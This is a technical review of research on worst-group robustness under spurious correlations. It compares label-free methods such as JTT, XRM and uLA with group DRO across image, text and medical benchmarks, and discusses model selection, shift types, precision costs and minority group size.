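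Overall accuracy fails so badly mainly because of class imbalance. About 85% of the CelebA validation faces are not blond, so a model can score well while doing poorly on blond people of both sexes. Worst-class accuracy reveals that failure, but not a failure on a small group inside a large class. The validation set has 2,874 blond women and 182 blond men. If a model is right on 89.1% of the women and 47.2% of the men, as ERM was on the test data in the JTT paper, its accuracy on the blond class is 86.6%, only 2.5 points below its accuracy on the women. A second model that did 30 points better on the men and 2 points worse on the women would have slightly lower class accuracy, so it would lose to the first under worst-class selection.

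The loss on CelebA also had a standard deviation of 6.3 points, so some choices were much worse than average. Class accuracy should be even less informative on MultiNLI, because neutral pairs with a negation word make up only 2.9% of the neutral class in the training data. Waterbirds is the easy case because, with balanced backgrounds, a drop in accuracy on waterbirds on land lowers the accuracy on all waterbirds by half as much.

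A good selection rule also cannot help a method if none of its candidate models is good. In runs by Yang and colleagues with worst-class selection and no group labels anywhere, JTT scored higher than ERM on Waterbirds (71.2% vs. 69.1%) but lower on CelebA (48.3% vs. 57.6%), MultiNLI (65.1% vs. 66.4%) and CivilComments (51.0% vs. 63.2%). JTT's CelebA score is not far above the 40.6% that Liu and colleagues got when tuning for average accuracy.

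### Methods that use no group labels at all

Claims that a method needs no group labels need checking, because they often refer only to training labels. *Dual-Branch Cross-Projection Debiasing through Diffusion-based Disentanglement* (2026) lists JTT among the methods without group information, although the paper selects checkpoints by worst-group validation accuracy. *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (2025) is more explicit about where each method uses group labels, and notes that every method in its comparison uses them to choose the final model.

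Methods that use no group labels, even for tuning, infer the groups in the validation set. Pezeshki and colleagues' XRM (cross-risk minimization) trains twin networks on separate halves of the training data and infers groups from the mistakes each twin makes on the other's half. It also changes labels during training. If the twin that did not train on an example confidently predicts a different class, XRM may replace the example's label with that prediction. With two classes, the probability of a replacement is 2p − 1, where p is the twin's confidence, so a wrong prediction at 0.9 changes the label 80% of the time and one at 0.55 only 10% of the time. Training on the changed labels makes the twins rely more and more on the shortcut.

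After training, XRM assigns an example to the minority environment of its class if either twin predicts its original label incorrectly. Since this works on validation data too, group DRO can use the inferred groups for both training and tuning. XRM chooses the twins' own settings by picking those that leave the most labels changed at the end of training. On Waterbirds, the number of changed labels correlated strongly with the final model's worst-group accuracy.

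Pezeshki and colleagues ran group DRO with classes in place of groups, with XRM's groups and with the true groups, averaging over ten runs:

| | ERM, no group labels | Group DRO, classes | Group DRO, XRM groups | Group DRO, true groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 66.4 | 67.3 | 88.1 | 86.5 |
| CelebA | 54.3 | 68.4 | 89.1 | 88.3 |
| MultiNLI | 67.9 | 68.6 | 72.1 | 73.4 |
| CivilComments | 67.2 | 66.6 | 72.2 | 73.8 |
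| Mean | 63.9 | 67.7 | 80.4 | 80.5 |

When scores are averaged across the datasets, XRM closes 99% of the gap. It closes about 76% on each of the two text datasets and slightly more than 100% on the image datasets. The MultiNLI result needs some caution, because group DRO reached 77.7% on that dataset in its original paper, and XRM would close only 43% of the gap to that score.

The same experiments separate the benefit of group labels for tuning from their benefit for training. With group labels for tuning only, ERM rose from 67.2% to 74.0% on CivilComments, level with group DRO, and from 67.9% to 72.0% on MultiNLI. On CelebA it rose only from 54.3% to 55.1%. Idrissi and colleagues got 79.7% from ERM on CelebA with a different search, so the benefit of validation labels also depends on whether the search includes a good model to select.

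XRM's groups do not fully replace the true ones. When Pezeshki and colleagues cut every group to the size of the smallest, using XRM's groups instead of the true ones lowered accuracy from 87.1% to 77.7% on Waterbirds and from 71.1% to 44.6% on CivilComments.

Tsirigotis, Monteiro and colleagues (2023), in *Group Robust Classification Without Any Group Information*, obtain a biased model in another way. Their method, uLA (unsupervised logit adjustment), usually starts with a network that has learned features from the training images without any class labels. It freezes those features and fits a linear classifier to the classes. Such a simple classifier cannot memorize the exceptions, so its predictions tend to follow the shortcut. The method then trains the final network with an adjustment to each class score:

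adjusted score for class y = network's score for y + η × log(share of class y among examples with the same biased prediction)

The second term accounts for what the shortcut already predicts, and the network has to learn the rest. At test time, uLA drops the adjustment. With η = 0, training is the same as ERM.

For tuning, uLA divides the validation set by true class and biased prediction, which gives four cells in a two-class task, and uses the accuracy in the worst cell as the score. Blond people whom the biased classifier labels non-blond form their own cell, so the score can reveal failures that worst-class accuracy can hide by averaging over the whole class. On a corrupted version of the CIFAR-10 image dataset, where the score was the average over the cells, it correlated more strongly with group-balanced test accuracy when the biased model's features were learned without class labels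 (0.82) than when the model was trained on the classes from the start (0.69).

uLA reached a worst-group accuracy of 86.1% on Waterbirds and 86.5% on CelebA, where the standard deviation was 3.7. Based on the scores in the paper's table, uLA closes 72% of the gap between ERM and group DRO on Waterbirds and 94% on CelebA.

The neural classification trees in *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* use a similar score, the lowest validation accuracy over the easy and hard branches that the tree itself assigns examples to. *Trained Models Tell Us How to Make Them Robust to Spurious Correlation* (2024) splits the validation set with EIIL, then by class, and selects the model with the best accuracy on the worst part. *SAGE* does not use the benchmarks' validation sets in its procedure and takes its classifier's training settings from Sagawa and colleagues. Other settings still have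 to be chosen, and in one experiment on Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy ranged from 84.1% to 88.6% depending on how many synthetic images per cluster were used to refit the last layer.

The table compares these methods with simpler ones that Yang and colleagues ran without group labels. It also includes MaskTune, which hides the image regions that a trained model relies on most and then continues training. Tsirigotis and colleagues list its published scores.

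| Method | Basis for choosing settings | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|
| JTT | worst class | 71.2 | 48.3 |
| Class resampling | worst class | 70.0 | 74.1 |
| DFR with classes as groups | worst class | 89.0 | 73.7 |
| MaskTune | no validation step | 86.4 | 78.0 |
| uLA | worst cell of class and biased prediction | 86.1 | 86.5 |
| XRM with group DRO | changed labels, then worst inferred group | 88.1 | 89.1 |
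| Classification trees | worst branch | 88.0 | 86.1 |
| SAGE | settings from earlier work | 89.5 | 85.7 |

CelebA provides better evidence than Waterbirds. On Waterbirds, DFR matches the best of the newer methods using only balanced classes, probably because it normally refits its last layer on the balanced validation images. CelebA's validation set keeps its natural proportions, and on CelebA, uLA, XRM, the trees and SAGE score 11 to 15 points higher than class resampling.

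A correction that takes much less computation closes less of the gap to group DRO. *Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail* (2026) describes a method that corrects a trained network only when it makes predictions, without using group labels or changing the network's parameters. The method raised worst-group accuracy from 45.9% to 63.8% on Waterbirds and from 43.4% to 53.8% on CelebA.

### Why some assumption is unavoidable

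Lin, Tan and colleagues (2022), in *ZIN*, proved that no method can identify the spurious feature from inputs and class labels alone. Their example has a yes-or-no label and two features, which we can think of as the shape and colour of a digit. In the training data, both features match the label in 63.75% of cases, only the shape matches in 11.25%, only the colour in 21.25%, and neither in 3.75%. Two different processes could have produced these data:

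- Shape determines the label, with 25% noise. Colour depends on the label and matches it 80% of the time in one environment and 90% in another.
- Colour determines the label, with 15% noise. Shape depends on the label and matches it 80% of the time in one environment and 70% in another.

A model should use shape under the first process, because the link between colour and label changes between environments, and colour under the second. Mixing the two environments in equal parts gives identical proportions under both processes, so more data would not help distinguish them. The general theorem is that, for any data of this kind, another process with different stable features could have produced the same distribution.

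Lin and colleagues then built both versions from images of handwritten digits. At test time the spurious feature matched the label only 10% of the time. Besides ERM and two label-free methods, they tested invariant risk minimization (IRM), which looks for features that support the same classifier in every environment and needs to know which environment each example comes from. Test accuracies were:

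| | Shape is the stable feature | Colour is the stable feature |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 14.5 | 80.1 |
| Learning from Failure | 21.2 | 74.2 |
| EIIL | 67.2 | 17.8 |
| IRM with environment labels | 66.4 | 84.7 |

EIIL discards colour whether shape or colour is the stable feature, because colour is easier to learn. That is correct when shape is stable but seriously harmful when colour is. Pezeshki and colleagues found the same weakness in XRM. With group DRO, XRM reached 71% accuracy when shape was stable and 57% when colour was, compared with 37% and 85% for ERM.

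Group labels solve the problem because whoever records the background of each picture has already decided that the background should not matter. A validation set without them is only another sample from the same distribution, so it doesn't help. JTT may have needed so few group labels because this decision takes no data, and there only have to be enough labelled examples to measure accuracy.

The theorem is less discouraging for Waterbirds than for the coloured digits. In Lin and colleagues' digit example, neither shape nor colour always matches the label, so no model can be accurate both where only the shape matches and where only the colour does. In Waterbirds, if a bird's shape identifies its class in every picture, a model that uses shape is accurate in all four groups, whichever attribute defines them. The difficulty is then getting a network to learn shape from a training set in which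 the background is nearly as informative and easier to learn.

For that purpose, JTT, Learning from Failure, EIIL, XRM and the classification trees all assume that the spurious feature is the one a network learns first. *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* gives a formula for how much depends on this. Let ρ be the share of examples that fit the correlation and ε the share of predictions that do not follow the spurious feature. The share of exceptions among the first model's errors is then

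(1 − ε)(1 − ρ) / [ ερ + (1 − ε)(1 − ρ) ]

With ρ = 0.95, as on Waterbirds, exceptions make up 72% of the errors at ε = 0.02 but only 17% at ε = 0.2. In JTT's actual error set, roughly 46% of the birds were on the wrong background, which corresponds to an ε of about 0.06. The trees' selection score has the same weakness as their training because both rely on the branches. If the examples in a rare group are easy to learn, they never reach the hard branch, so the score cannot reflect a failure on them.

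uLA assumes that a linear classifier will pick up the shortcut from features learned without class labels. *SAGE* assumes that the spurious attribute shapes the clusters in a pretrained network's features and that rare clusters correspond to neglected groups, though it acknowledges that some rare clusters may reflect pose or lighting instead. Kumar assumes that a trained network memorizes the exceptions. The blurring test needs a blur strength instead of a stopping time, and Kumar set it to about a tenth of the image width without testing other values. Tuning by worst-class accuracy works only if a failing group is large enough to lower the accuracy of its whole class.

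None of these assumptions can be confirmed from the unlabelled data. Waterbirds and CelebA became benchmarks because ERM fails on them through a known shortcut, so the assumptions are likely to hold there. Lin and colleagues suggest using information that often comes with the data, such as the time or location of a recording. Their method uses this information to learn how to divide the examples into environments, and trains a model to predict well in all of them. They prove that the method finds the stable features if the extra information meets certain conditions, and fails if it does not.

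## On which kinds of shift does the gap survive?

Most of the evidence comes from Waterbirds and CelebA, where a known shortcut misleads the model. But a model can also fail on a group because its class is rare, because its attribute is rare, or because the training data contain nothing like it. Yang and colleagues separated these cases in *Change is Hard* and compared 20 methods on all of them.

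### Four kinds of shift

Yang and colleagues describe an input by its core features, which determine the class (such as the shape of a bird), and an attribute a, which does not (such as the background). Bayes' theorem then splits the probability of class y into three factors:

P(y | x) = [P(core | y) / P(core)] × [P(a | y, core) / P(a | core)] × P(y)

The first factor is the evidence from the core features, which is assumed to be the same in training and testing. The second is how often the attribute occurs within class y, divided by how often it occurs overall. The third is the frequency of the class. On Waterbirds, 95% of the training waterbirds appear over water, compared with 26% of all training birds. If we ignore the conditioning on core features, the second factor multiplies the probability of "waterbird" by about 3.7 over water and by about 0.07 over land.

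The four shifts distort the second or third factor in different ways:

- *Spurious correlation*: in training but not in testing, an attribute occurs much more often with one class than in general. Water backgrounds in Waterbirds are an example.
- *Attribute imbalance*: some values of the attribute are much rarer than others in training. Only about 7% of the sentence pairs in MultiNLI contain a negation word.
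- *Class imbalance*: one class is much rarer than another. In the CheXpert collection of chest X-rays, about 10% of the images show no disease.
- *Attribute generalization*: the test data contain attributes that never occur in training. In ImageNetBG, a model learns to recognise objects in their usual surroundings, and the test puts them on random backgrounds.

Many datasets combine several shifts. Waterbirds has the first three, and CelebA has a spurious correlation and class imbalance. Yang and colleagues list MultiNLI under attribute imbalance alone, which is debatable because a negation word is also a strong hint of a contradiction. They measure correlation over the whole dataset, on a scale from 0 to 1. MultiNLI scores only 0.04, compared with 0.67 for Waterbirds, because so few MultiNLI pairs contain a negation word.

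### The benchmark

The benchmark's 12 datasets are the four standard ones, four more image datasets and four medical ones. For each method and dataset, Yang and colleagues tried 16 random combinations of settings, chose the best on validation data and reran it with three random seeds. They trained over 10,000 models.

Three of the 20 methods cannot run without group labels. That leaves ERM and 16 alternatives to compare when there are no group labels at all and each method's settings are chosen by worst-class accuracy. All 16 beat ERM on the worst group on Waterbirds, and 12 did on CelebA. Only three did on MultiNLI, each by 0.4 points, and the largest gain on ImageNetBG was 1.4 points. Yang and colleagues conclude that existing methods help with spurious correlations and class imbalance, hardly help with attribute imbalance, and do not help with unseen attributes.

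### How much of the gap remains

A small gain over ERM is less of a shortcoming for label-free methods if group DRO does no better than they do. The "GroupDRO" row in the paper's main table uses classes as groups, so it doesn't show how group DRO performs with the true groups. The appendix reports those results, and the table below compares them with the label-free results. "Gap left" is group DRO's score minus the best label-free score.

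| | Shifts | ERM | Best of CVaR DRO, Learning from Failure and JTT | Class resampling | Best label-free method | Group DRO, true groups | Gap left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | spurious, attribute, class | 69.1 | 75.5 | 70.0 | 89.0 | 78.6 | −10.4 |
| CelebA | spurious, class | 57.6 | 60.2 | 74.1 | 74.1 | 89.0 | 14.9 |
| MetaShift | spurious | 82.1 | 83.5 | 81.0 | 85.1 | 85.6 | 0.5 |
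| CivilComments | attribute, class | 63.2 | 62.9 | 61.0 | 68.6 | 70.6 | 2.0 |
| MultiNLI | attribute | 66.4 | 65.1 | 66.8 | 66.8 | 76.0 | 9.2 |
| NICO++ | attribute, class, unseen | 35.0 | 30.6 | 30.6 | 38.0 | 37.8 | −0.2 |
| ImageNetBG | unseen | 76.8 | 77.0 | 77.7 | 78.2 | no group labels | – |
| Living17 | unseen | 5.7 | 7.0 | 6.7 | 9.3 | no group labels | – |

The "best label-free" column makes the gap look smaller because it picks the best of 16 methods by test score. But Yang and colleagues also chose the group DRO models by worst-group accuracy on the test set, to find the best possible performance, which makes the gap look larger. The same rule raises ERM from 57.6% to 62.6% on CelebA, so part of the remaining gap comes from better model selection rather than from training with group labels.

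The results for spurious correlations vary by dataset. On MetaShift, where the spurious feature is an indoor or outdoor background, the gap started at only 3.5 points, and retraining the classifier with reweighted classes closed most of it. On Waterbirds, the best label-free method was DFR with classes in place of groups, which was helped by the balanced validation images. Group DRO also scored far below its published 91.4% there. DFR with the true groups reached 91.0%, so group labels still improved DFR by 2 points.

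CelebA keeps almost half of its gap, and CVaR DRO, Learning from Failure and JTT close very little of it. *FairDropout* (2025) later used the same framework to test a method that switches off neurons in patterns tied to individual training examples. It reports 75.6% on CelebA, compared with 74.1% for class resampling, a small difference given standard deviations of about 2 points. On MetaShift, the method reached 85.9%, level with group DRO. But two methods outside the benchmark, XRM and uLA, matched or nearly matched group DRO on CelebA in their own papers, so the CelebA gap may depend more on which methods the benchmark includes than on the type of shift.

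A recent comparison in *SAGE* also shows little need for group labels when the problem is a spurious correlation. DISC, a label-free method, scores 88.7% on Waterbirds, which closes 93% of the gap. On a harder version of MetaShift, it scores 73.5%, compared with 72.8% for DFR with group labels.

On MultiNLI, by contrast, almost the whole gap remains, with the best label-free method recovering 0.4 of 9.6 points. On CivilComments, which has both attribute and class imbalance, a mild form of class reweighting recovers 5.4 of 7.4 points, although ordinary class resampling does worse than ERM.

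### Are the features or the classifier at fault?

To find out why the results differ by shift, Yang and colleagues split each network into a feature extractor and a final classifier. They trained each part with ordinary sampling, balanced sampling or reweighting, and averaged the results over the datasets with each dominant shift. These are the changes in worst-group accuracy relative to ERM, in points:

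| | Spurious correlation | Attribute imbalance | Class imbalance | Unseen attributes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced training of the features | −0.3 | +1.1 | −0.2 | −0.4 |
| Balanced training of the classifier | +8.1 | +0.0 | +11.9 | −0.4 |

Correcting the classifier is enough under spurious correlation and class imbalance, which fits DFR's premise that ERM's features are usable. It has no effect under attribute imbalance, where balanced training of the features helps slightly. Yang and colleagues conclude that, contrary to earlier claims, ERM's features are not good enough for every shift.

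The 1.1 points are weak evidence for that conclusion. Unless the paper specifies otherwise, its results are for the setting without group labels. In that setting, "balanced" means balanced by class, and class balancing changes almost nothing on MultiNLI.

The appendix has a better test, in which the methods are given the true groups. On MultiNLI, retraining only the classifier reached at most 70.7%, while group DRO on the whole network reached 76.0%. On MIMIC-CXR, which also has attribute imbalance alone, the figures were 71.0% and 74.4%. On CelebA, in contrast, retraining the last layer was enough to match group DRO (90.4% against 89.0%). These results support the view that attribute imbalance also harms the features.

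Later results suggest that the damage is smaller than it looks. *Diverse Prototypical Ensembles Improve Robustness to Subpopulation Shift* (To, Wilson and colleagues, 2025) kept ERM's features fixed and replaced the final layer with 15 small classifiers. Each classifier learns one point per class, called a prototype, and classifies an example by its distance from these points. A penalty pushes prototypes of the same class apart so that they cover different parts of it. Each classifier also trains on a different class-balanced sample of the validation data, and the final prediction averages all 15.

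With group labels on the validation set, this method reached 74.8% on MultiNLI using the standard ERM features. Two other last-layer methods in the same table, with scores taken from their own papers, reached 74.3% and 74.7%. The best whole-network methods in the table, including group DRO, reached about 78%. So a better final layer recovers about 8 of the roughly 11 points between ERM and those methods if group labels are available, and better features would add only about 3 more.

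Without group labels, the ensemble scored 69.3% on the standard features and 70.9% on features from longer training. On MultiNLI, then, label-free methods seem to lack mainly information about the groups. The ensemble may still have gained some group information through tuning, because To and colleagues describe choosing settings by worst-group accuracy on validation data. *Improving Group Robustness on Spurious Correlation via Evidential Alignment* (2025) reports another label-free method that beats DFR on MultiNLI. However, DFR is a weak baseline on this dataset, since it reached only 68.5% with the true groups in the benchmark by Yang and colleagues.

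### Attributes that never occur in training

Group DRO cannot help groups without training examples, because there is no loss to weight. ImageNetBG and Living17 have no group labels. In NICO++, a set of 60 kinds of object in six contexts such as grass or water, some combinations of object and context have no training images. When Yang and colleagues chose both models by their test scores, group DRO reached 37.8% there and ERM 37.6%. Group DRO had no real advantage over ERM on this kind of shift, so label-free training had no gap to close.

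Absolute performance can still be very poor. Living17 has 17 classes of animal, and its test set contains subclasses that are missing from training. ERM's accuracy on its worst class was 5.7%, about what random guessing would give. The 27.7% in the paper's main table is the average accuracy.

To and colleagues report large gains on all three datasets: from 76.8% to 87.9% on ImageNetBG, from 35.0% to 50.0% on NICO++ and from 48.0% to 54.0% on Living17. These gains have other possible explanations:

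- On ImageNetBG, stronger data augmentation and longer training alone raised ERM to 86.4%. Adding the ensemble to that network brought 1.7 points more.
- On NICO++, the combinations missing from training are still present in the validation set, and the ensemble trains on validation images, so it may have seen them. The worst group also seems to have only a handful of test images, since several methods score exactly 33.3% or 50.0% in every run.
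- Living17 comes from ImageNet. Yang and colleagues trained their networks on it from scratch, while To and colleagues describe using pretrained ones. A network pretrained on ImageNet may already know the "unseen" animals, which would explain why their ERM baseline is so much higher.

Yang and colleagues found that more pretraining data helped where changes to the training objective did not. They pretrained one type of image network on increasingly large image collections, then fine-tuned it with ERM. Increasing the pretraining set from 1.2 million to 14 million images raised worst-group accuracy from 33.3% to 50.0% on NICO++ and from 49.4% to 69.9% on Waterbirds. Pretraining on 3.6 billion Instagram photographs raised the Waterbirds figure to 82.7%. When the training set has no examples of a group, information about that group has to come from another source, such as pretraining.

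### Medical data

The medical datasets separate class imbalance from attribute imbalance better than the standard benchmarks. In CheXpert and MIMIC-CXR, the model predicts from an X-ray whether the patient has any disease, and the groups combine that label with race and gender. In MIMICNotes, the model uses notes from the first 48 hours of a hospital stay to predict whether the patient will die, and the attribute is gender. CXRMultisite merges the two X-ray collections so that 90% of the pneumonia patients come from one and 90% of the healthy patients come from the other, which makes the hospital a spurious feature.

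| | Shifts | ERM | Best of CVaR DRO, Learning from Failure and JTT | Class resampling | Best label-free method | Group DRO, true groups | Gap left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CheXpert | attribute, class | 41.7 | 60.4 | 74.3 | 75.8 | 74.5 | −1.3 |
| MIMICNotes | class | 24.2 | 65.9 | 67.1 | 73.1 | 72.6 | −0.5 |
| MIMIC-CXR | attribute | 68.6 | 68.0 | 67.5 | 68.7 | 74.4 | 5.7 |
| CXRMultisite | spurious, attribute, class | 0.0 | 5.4 | 0.1 | 5.4 | 19.3 | 13.9 |

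On CheXpert, class resampling closes 99% of the gap and JTT closes 57%. Demographic labels did not improve group DRO, which scored 74.7% with the two classes as its groups and 74.5% with race and gender included. Longer training and stronger augmentation would eliminate the gap, since To and colleagues report 75.6% for ERM trained this way.

MIMIC-CXR has the same task and the same kinds of groups, but its classes are closer in size, about 60% to 40%. None of the 16 label-free methods improved on ERM by more than 0.1 points, while group DRO with the true groups gained 5.8.

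The best label-free methods close all of the gap to group DRO under class imbalance (MIMICNotes and CheXpert) and 3% of it under attribute imbalance (MultiNLI and MIMIC-CXR). Under spurious correlation, they close 56% on CelebA and MetaShift, or 89% with Waterbirds included. These percentages come from adding up the gaps on datasets where one kind of shift dominates, and each rests on two or three datasets.

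Label-free methods can fail badly when a spurious correlation and a rare class occur together, as in CXRMultisite. Under 2% of its test patients have pneumonia. ERM labels everyone healthy, which gives it 98.3% average accuracy and 0% on the worst group. Group DRO on classes gets about 90% of each class right but 0% of the worst group, and its accuracy averaged equally over the four groups is 50.2%. A model that only recognised the hospital would get almost exactly these scores, including the 90% on each class, so worst-class accuracy does not reveal this failure. Learning from Failure reaches 5.4% on the worst group, but this is no real improvement because its average accuracy is 9.9%.

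Group DRO's 19.3% has a standard deviation of 13.7 points even with the true groups, and the smallest group has only 574 training images. Using group labels for tuning may be especially valuable on this kind of data, since JTT did far better on a similar pneumonia task, where Qiu and colleagues tuned it with group labels.

Demographic groups may also be the wrong groups to use. *Subgroups Matter for Robust Bias Mitigation* describes an X-ray model that performed differently for men and women. Later work traced the difference to chest drains and ECG wires, which the model used to predict disease and which were not equally common in men and women. Once researchers balanced the test data for these objects, the difference disappeared. Group DRO trained on sex alone would not have targeted the cause.

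### The cost in precision

Worst-group accuracy does not measure a class's precision, which is how often the model is right when it predicts that class. Yang and colleagues found a strong negative correlation between worst-group accuracy and *worst-case precision*, the lowest precision of any class.

The table below gives worst-group accuracy, worst-case precision and AUROC from their appendix. AUROC is the probability that a model scores a random member of a class higher for that class than a random non-member, so it measures how well the model ranks examples, regardless of its decision threshold.

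| | ERM | Class resampling | Group DRO, true groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| CheXpert | 41.7 / 42.3 / 85.4 | 74.3 / 29.0 / 86.3 | 74.5 / 28.3 / 86.0 |
| MIMICNotes | 24.2 / 60.3 / 85.2 | 67.1 / 30.5 / 85.1 | 72.6 / 25.7 / 85.0 |
| CelebA | 57.6 / 76.3 / 98.4 | 74.1 / 71.1 / 98.4 | 89.0 / 61.5 / 98.1 |
| Waterbirds | 69.1 / 60.7 / 91.0 | 70.0 / 64.9 / 92.8 | 78.6 / 70.9 / 95.5 |
| MultiNLI | 66.4 / 74.2 / 93.6 | 66.8 / 74.2 / 93.9 | 76.0 / 74.7 / 93.7 |

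On CheXpert and MIMICNotes, worst-group accuracy rises by over 30 points while AUROC hardly changes. The models rank patients about as well as before, so the gain must come mostly from predicting the rare class more often. Lowering ERM's decision threshold for that class might produce a similar gain.

Using class resampling to raise worst-group accuracy on CheXpert could do harm in a hospital. The rare class is "no finding", so raising worst-group accuracy means clearing more healthy patients, but resampling also clears more sick ones. Judging from the reported accuracies, if 100 of 1,000 X-rays showed no disease, ERM would correctly clear about 47 of the 100 healthy patients and wrongly clear about 60 of the 900 sick ones. Class resampling would correctly clear about 78 and wrongly clear about 180, three times as many as ERM. The model's probabilities also become less trustworthy, as the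 average difference between its confidence and its accuracy grows from 5 to 20 percentage points.

*Who Gets Missed in the Tail?* (2026) examines the choice of threshold for rare findings on chest X-rays. A group DRO model missed 88.8% of these findings in the MIMIC collection. Applying a threshold rule designed for rare findings to the same model lowered this to 80.6%. The paper's preferred system, which combines the rule with a different model, missed fewer, and on another X-ray collection it missed 24.9% on average. Group DRO is therefore a poor upper bound when the aim is to avoid missing rare diseases. Catching more of these findings also produces more alerts for doctors to check.

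The trade-off between worst-group accuracy and precision does not hold on every dataset. On Waterbirds, precision and AUROC rise with worst-group accuracy, as expected when a model stops relying on a misleading background and makes fewer false positives and false negatives. On MultiNLI, group DRO gains 9.6 points on the worst group with no loss of precision, and its average accuracy is 81.1%, compared with 81.0% for ERM. Group labels would therefore close the gap that label-free methods leave open on MultiNLI, with almost no loss of accuracy elsewhere.

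## How do group size and the strength of the correlation change the result?

A model can fail on a group because the group has few examples, or because a spurious feature predicts the label very well in the rest of the data. Benchmarks usually mix these two causes. If the spurious feature matches the label in a fraction ρ of n training examples, the other (1 − ρ) × n are exceptions, so a stronger correlation leaves fewer exceptions unless the dataset grows.

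The standard benchmarks combine group size and correlation strength in different ways. The table uses the group counts that Hill and colleagues list. The last two columns give the training accuracy of always guessing the most common class and of making the best guess from the spurious attribute alone.

| | Smallest group in training | Same group in the test set | Most common class | Best guess from the attribute |
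|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 56 | 642 | 76.8% | 95.0% |
| CelebA | 1,387 | 180 | 85.1% | 85.1% |
| CivilComments (four groups) | 12,731 | 6,455 | 88.7% | 88.7% |
| MultiNLI | 1,521 | 886 | 33.4% | 38.1% |

Waterbirds on land make up about 1% of the Waterbirds training set, and blond men make up about 1% of CelebA's, but there are 25 times as many blond men. The correlations also differ. A model that used only the background would correctly classify 95% of the Waterbirds training images. On CelebA, knowing a person's sex does not improve the best guess of hair color, because most men and most women aren't blond. Sex helps only when combined with other evidence or when the classes are balanced.

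### What a small group takes away

Error-based methods such as JTT get a weaker signal from a smaller minority group because a larger share of the first model's errors comes from the majority groups. Suppose that model follows the shortcut in 94% of its predictions, roughly what JTT's error set on Waterbirds implies. By the formula in *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification*, examples where the shortcut is wrong make up 80% of the model's errors if the shortcut is right for 80% of all examples, 45% if it is right for 95%, and 7% if it is right for 99.5%.

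CVaR DRO has a similar problem, because its bound covers a group only if the worst fraction it trains on is no larger than the group's share. If 2% of the labels are wrong and the group's share is 20%, the fraction can be set to 20%, and mislabelled examples then make up at most a tenth of it. If the group's share is 1%, the fraction can be no larger than 1%, so mislabelled examples can fill all of it, and the bound may then have little to do with the group's own loss.

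Group labels do not make up for a lack of examples. The bound on the worst group's loss that Zhang and colleagues proved contains this term:

C × √(8 × log(k/δ) / n_g)

C is the largest possible loss, k is the number of groups in the class, δ is the probability that the bound fails, and n_g is the size of the smallest group in the class. With C = 1, two groups and δ = 0.05, the term is 0.15 for the 1,387 blond men and 0.73 for the 56 waterbirds on land. Since the loss cannot exceed 1, a slack of 0.73 makes the guarantee almost uninformative.

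Group DRO also overfits small groups in practice. *Improved Group Robustness via Classifier Retraining on Independent Splits* (Nguyen, Zhang and Nguyen, 2022) reports that when group DRO was trained on Waterbirds, worst-group validation accuracy became unstable after about 100 epochs, while training accuracy stayed close to 100%. The paper's method trains the network by ERM on 70% of the training set, then applies group DRO only to the last layer, using the other 30%. A single linear layer has much less capacity to memorize a few dozen birds, and the resulting classifier generalized better.

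The *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* used even less data, mostly training sets of 800 examples. On one version of an artificial dataset of squares, the ERM model misclassified nearly all the minority examples. Group DRO corrected only about half of those errors and lost some accuracy on the majority groups. On another version, it corrected many more and kept accuracy on the majority groups high. When group DRO has too little data to learn from, its lead over ERM shrinks, and a label-free method can close a large share of the gap while still performing poorly on the minority group.

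### Why large networks memorize small groups

A network that relies on the shortcut can still get every training example right, including those where the shortcut fails. In a second 2020 paper, *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations*, Sagawa and others proposed that such a network uses the shortcut for the majority and memorizes the minority.

Idrissi and colleagues illustrate this with a simple model from that paper, which has two classes, a core feature, a spurious feature and 1,200 noise features unrelated to the class. A classifier using only the core feature would have an error probability of about 10⁻¹¹. The spurious feature has a correlation of only 0.8 with the class, but its scale is four times that of the core feature, so a classifier learns it much faster during training.

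When there are more noise features than training examples, each example has its own recognisable noise pattern. A linear classifier trained by ERM uses the spurious feature to separate the two majority groups and the noise patterns to memorize the minority examples, so it can reach perfect training accuracy. But a new minority example has a different noise pattern, so the classifier relies on the spurious feature and misclassifies it.

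To fit the training data, a classifier that relies on a shortcut must memorize each exception separately. The fewer exceptions there are, the easier this is compared with learning the core feature. Adding majority examples does not make memorization harder, so a larger dataset need not help. In experiments by Idrissi and colleagues, discarding majority examples until the groups were equal in size led the classifier to use the core feature. Balancing the groups by reweighting also worked, but only with careful early stopping, since the classifier could still memorize the minority examples if training continued.

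### How precisely can anyone measure a small group?

CelebA's test set has 180 blond men. If a model's true accuracy on this group is 80%, the standard error of the measured accuracy is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 180), or 3.0 points, and classifying one more man correctly raises the score by 0.56 points. At the same accuracy, the standard error is 1.6 points for the 642 waterbirds on land and 1.3 points for MultiNLI's 886 entailed pairs with a negation word.

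The standard deviations in published tables mostly leave out the uncertainty from testing on only 180 photographs of blond men in CelebA. They measure how much the score varies between training runs, and every run is tested on the same photographs, so more runs can't reduce this error. Two methods tested on the same photographs share some of the error, which makes the difference between their scores more precise than either score alone. A lead of two or three points could still easily disappear with a different sample of blond men.

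### Changing the ratio of minority to majority

Hill and colleagues compared ERM with last-layer retraining at minority-to-majority ratios of group sizes of 0.05, 0.1, 0.2, 0.5 and 1.0 within each class, keeping the total amount of data fixed.

On Waterbirds and CivilComments, this ratio sets both group size and correlation strength. At a ratio of 0.05, about 95% of each kind of bird appears on its usual background, and at 1.0 only half does. On CelebA and MultiNLI, the ratio should change only group size. The minority group in every class has the same attribute (men in CelebA, pairs with a negation word in MultiNLI), so giving every class the same ratio removes the correlation between attribute and class.

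Retraining the last layer at a given ratio gave about the same worst-group accuracy as training an ERM network at that ratio from the start, with the closest match on CivilComments. Across ratios, the two methods' accuracies had an average correlation of 0.997 on CivilComments, 0.93 on Waterbirds, 0.80 on MultiNLI and 0.75 on CelebA. MultiNLI and CelebA are the two datasets where the ratio should leave the spurious feature uncorrelated with the class. Their lower figures would make sense if group size alone has a smaller or less regular effect than size and correlation together.

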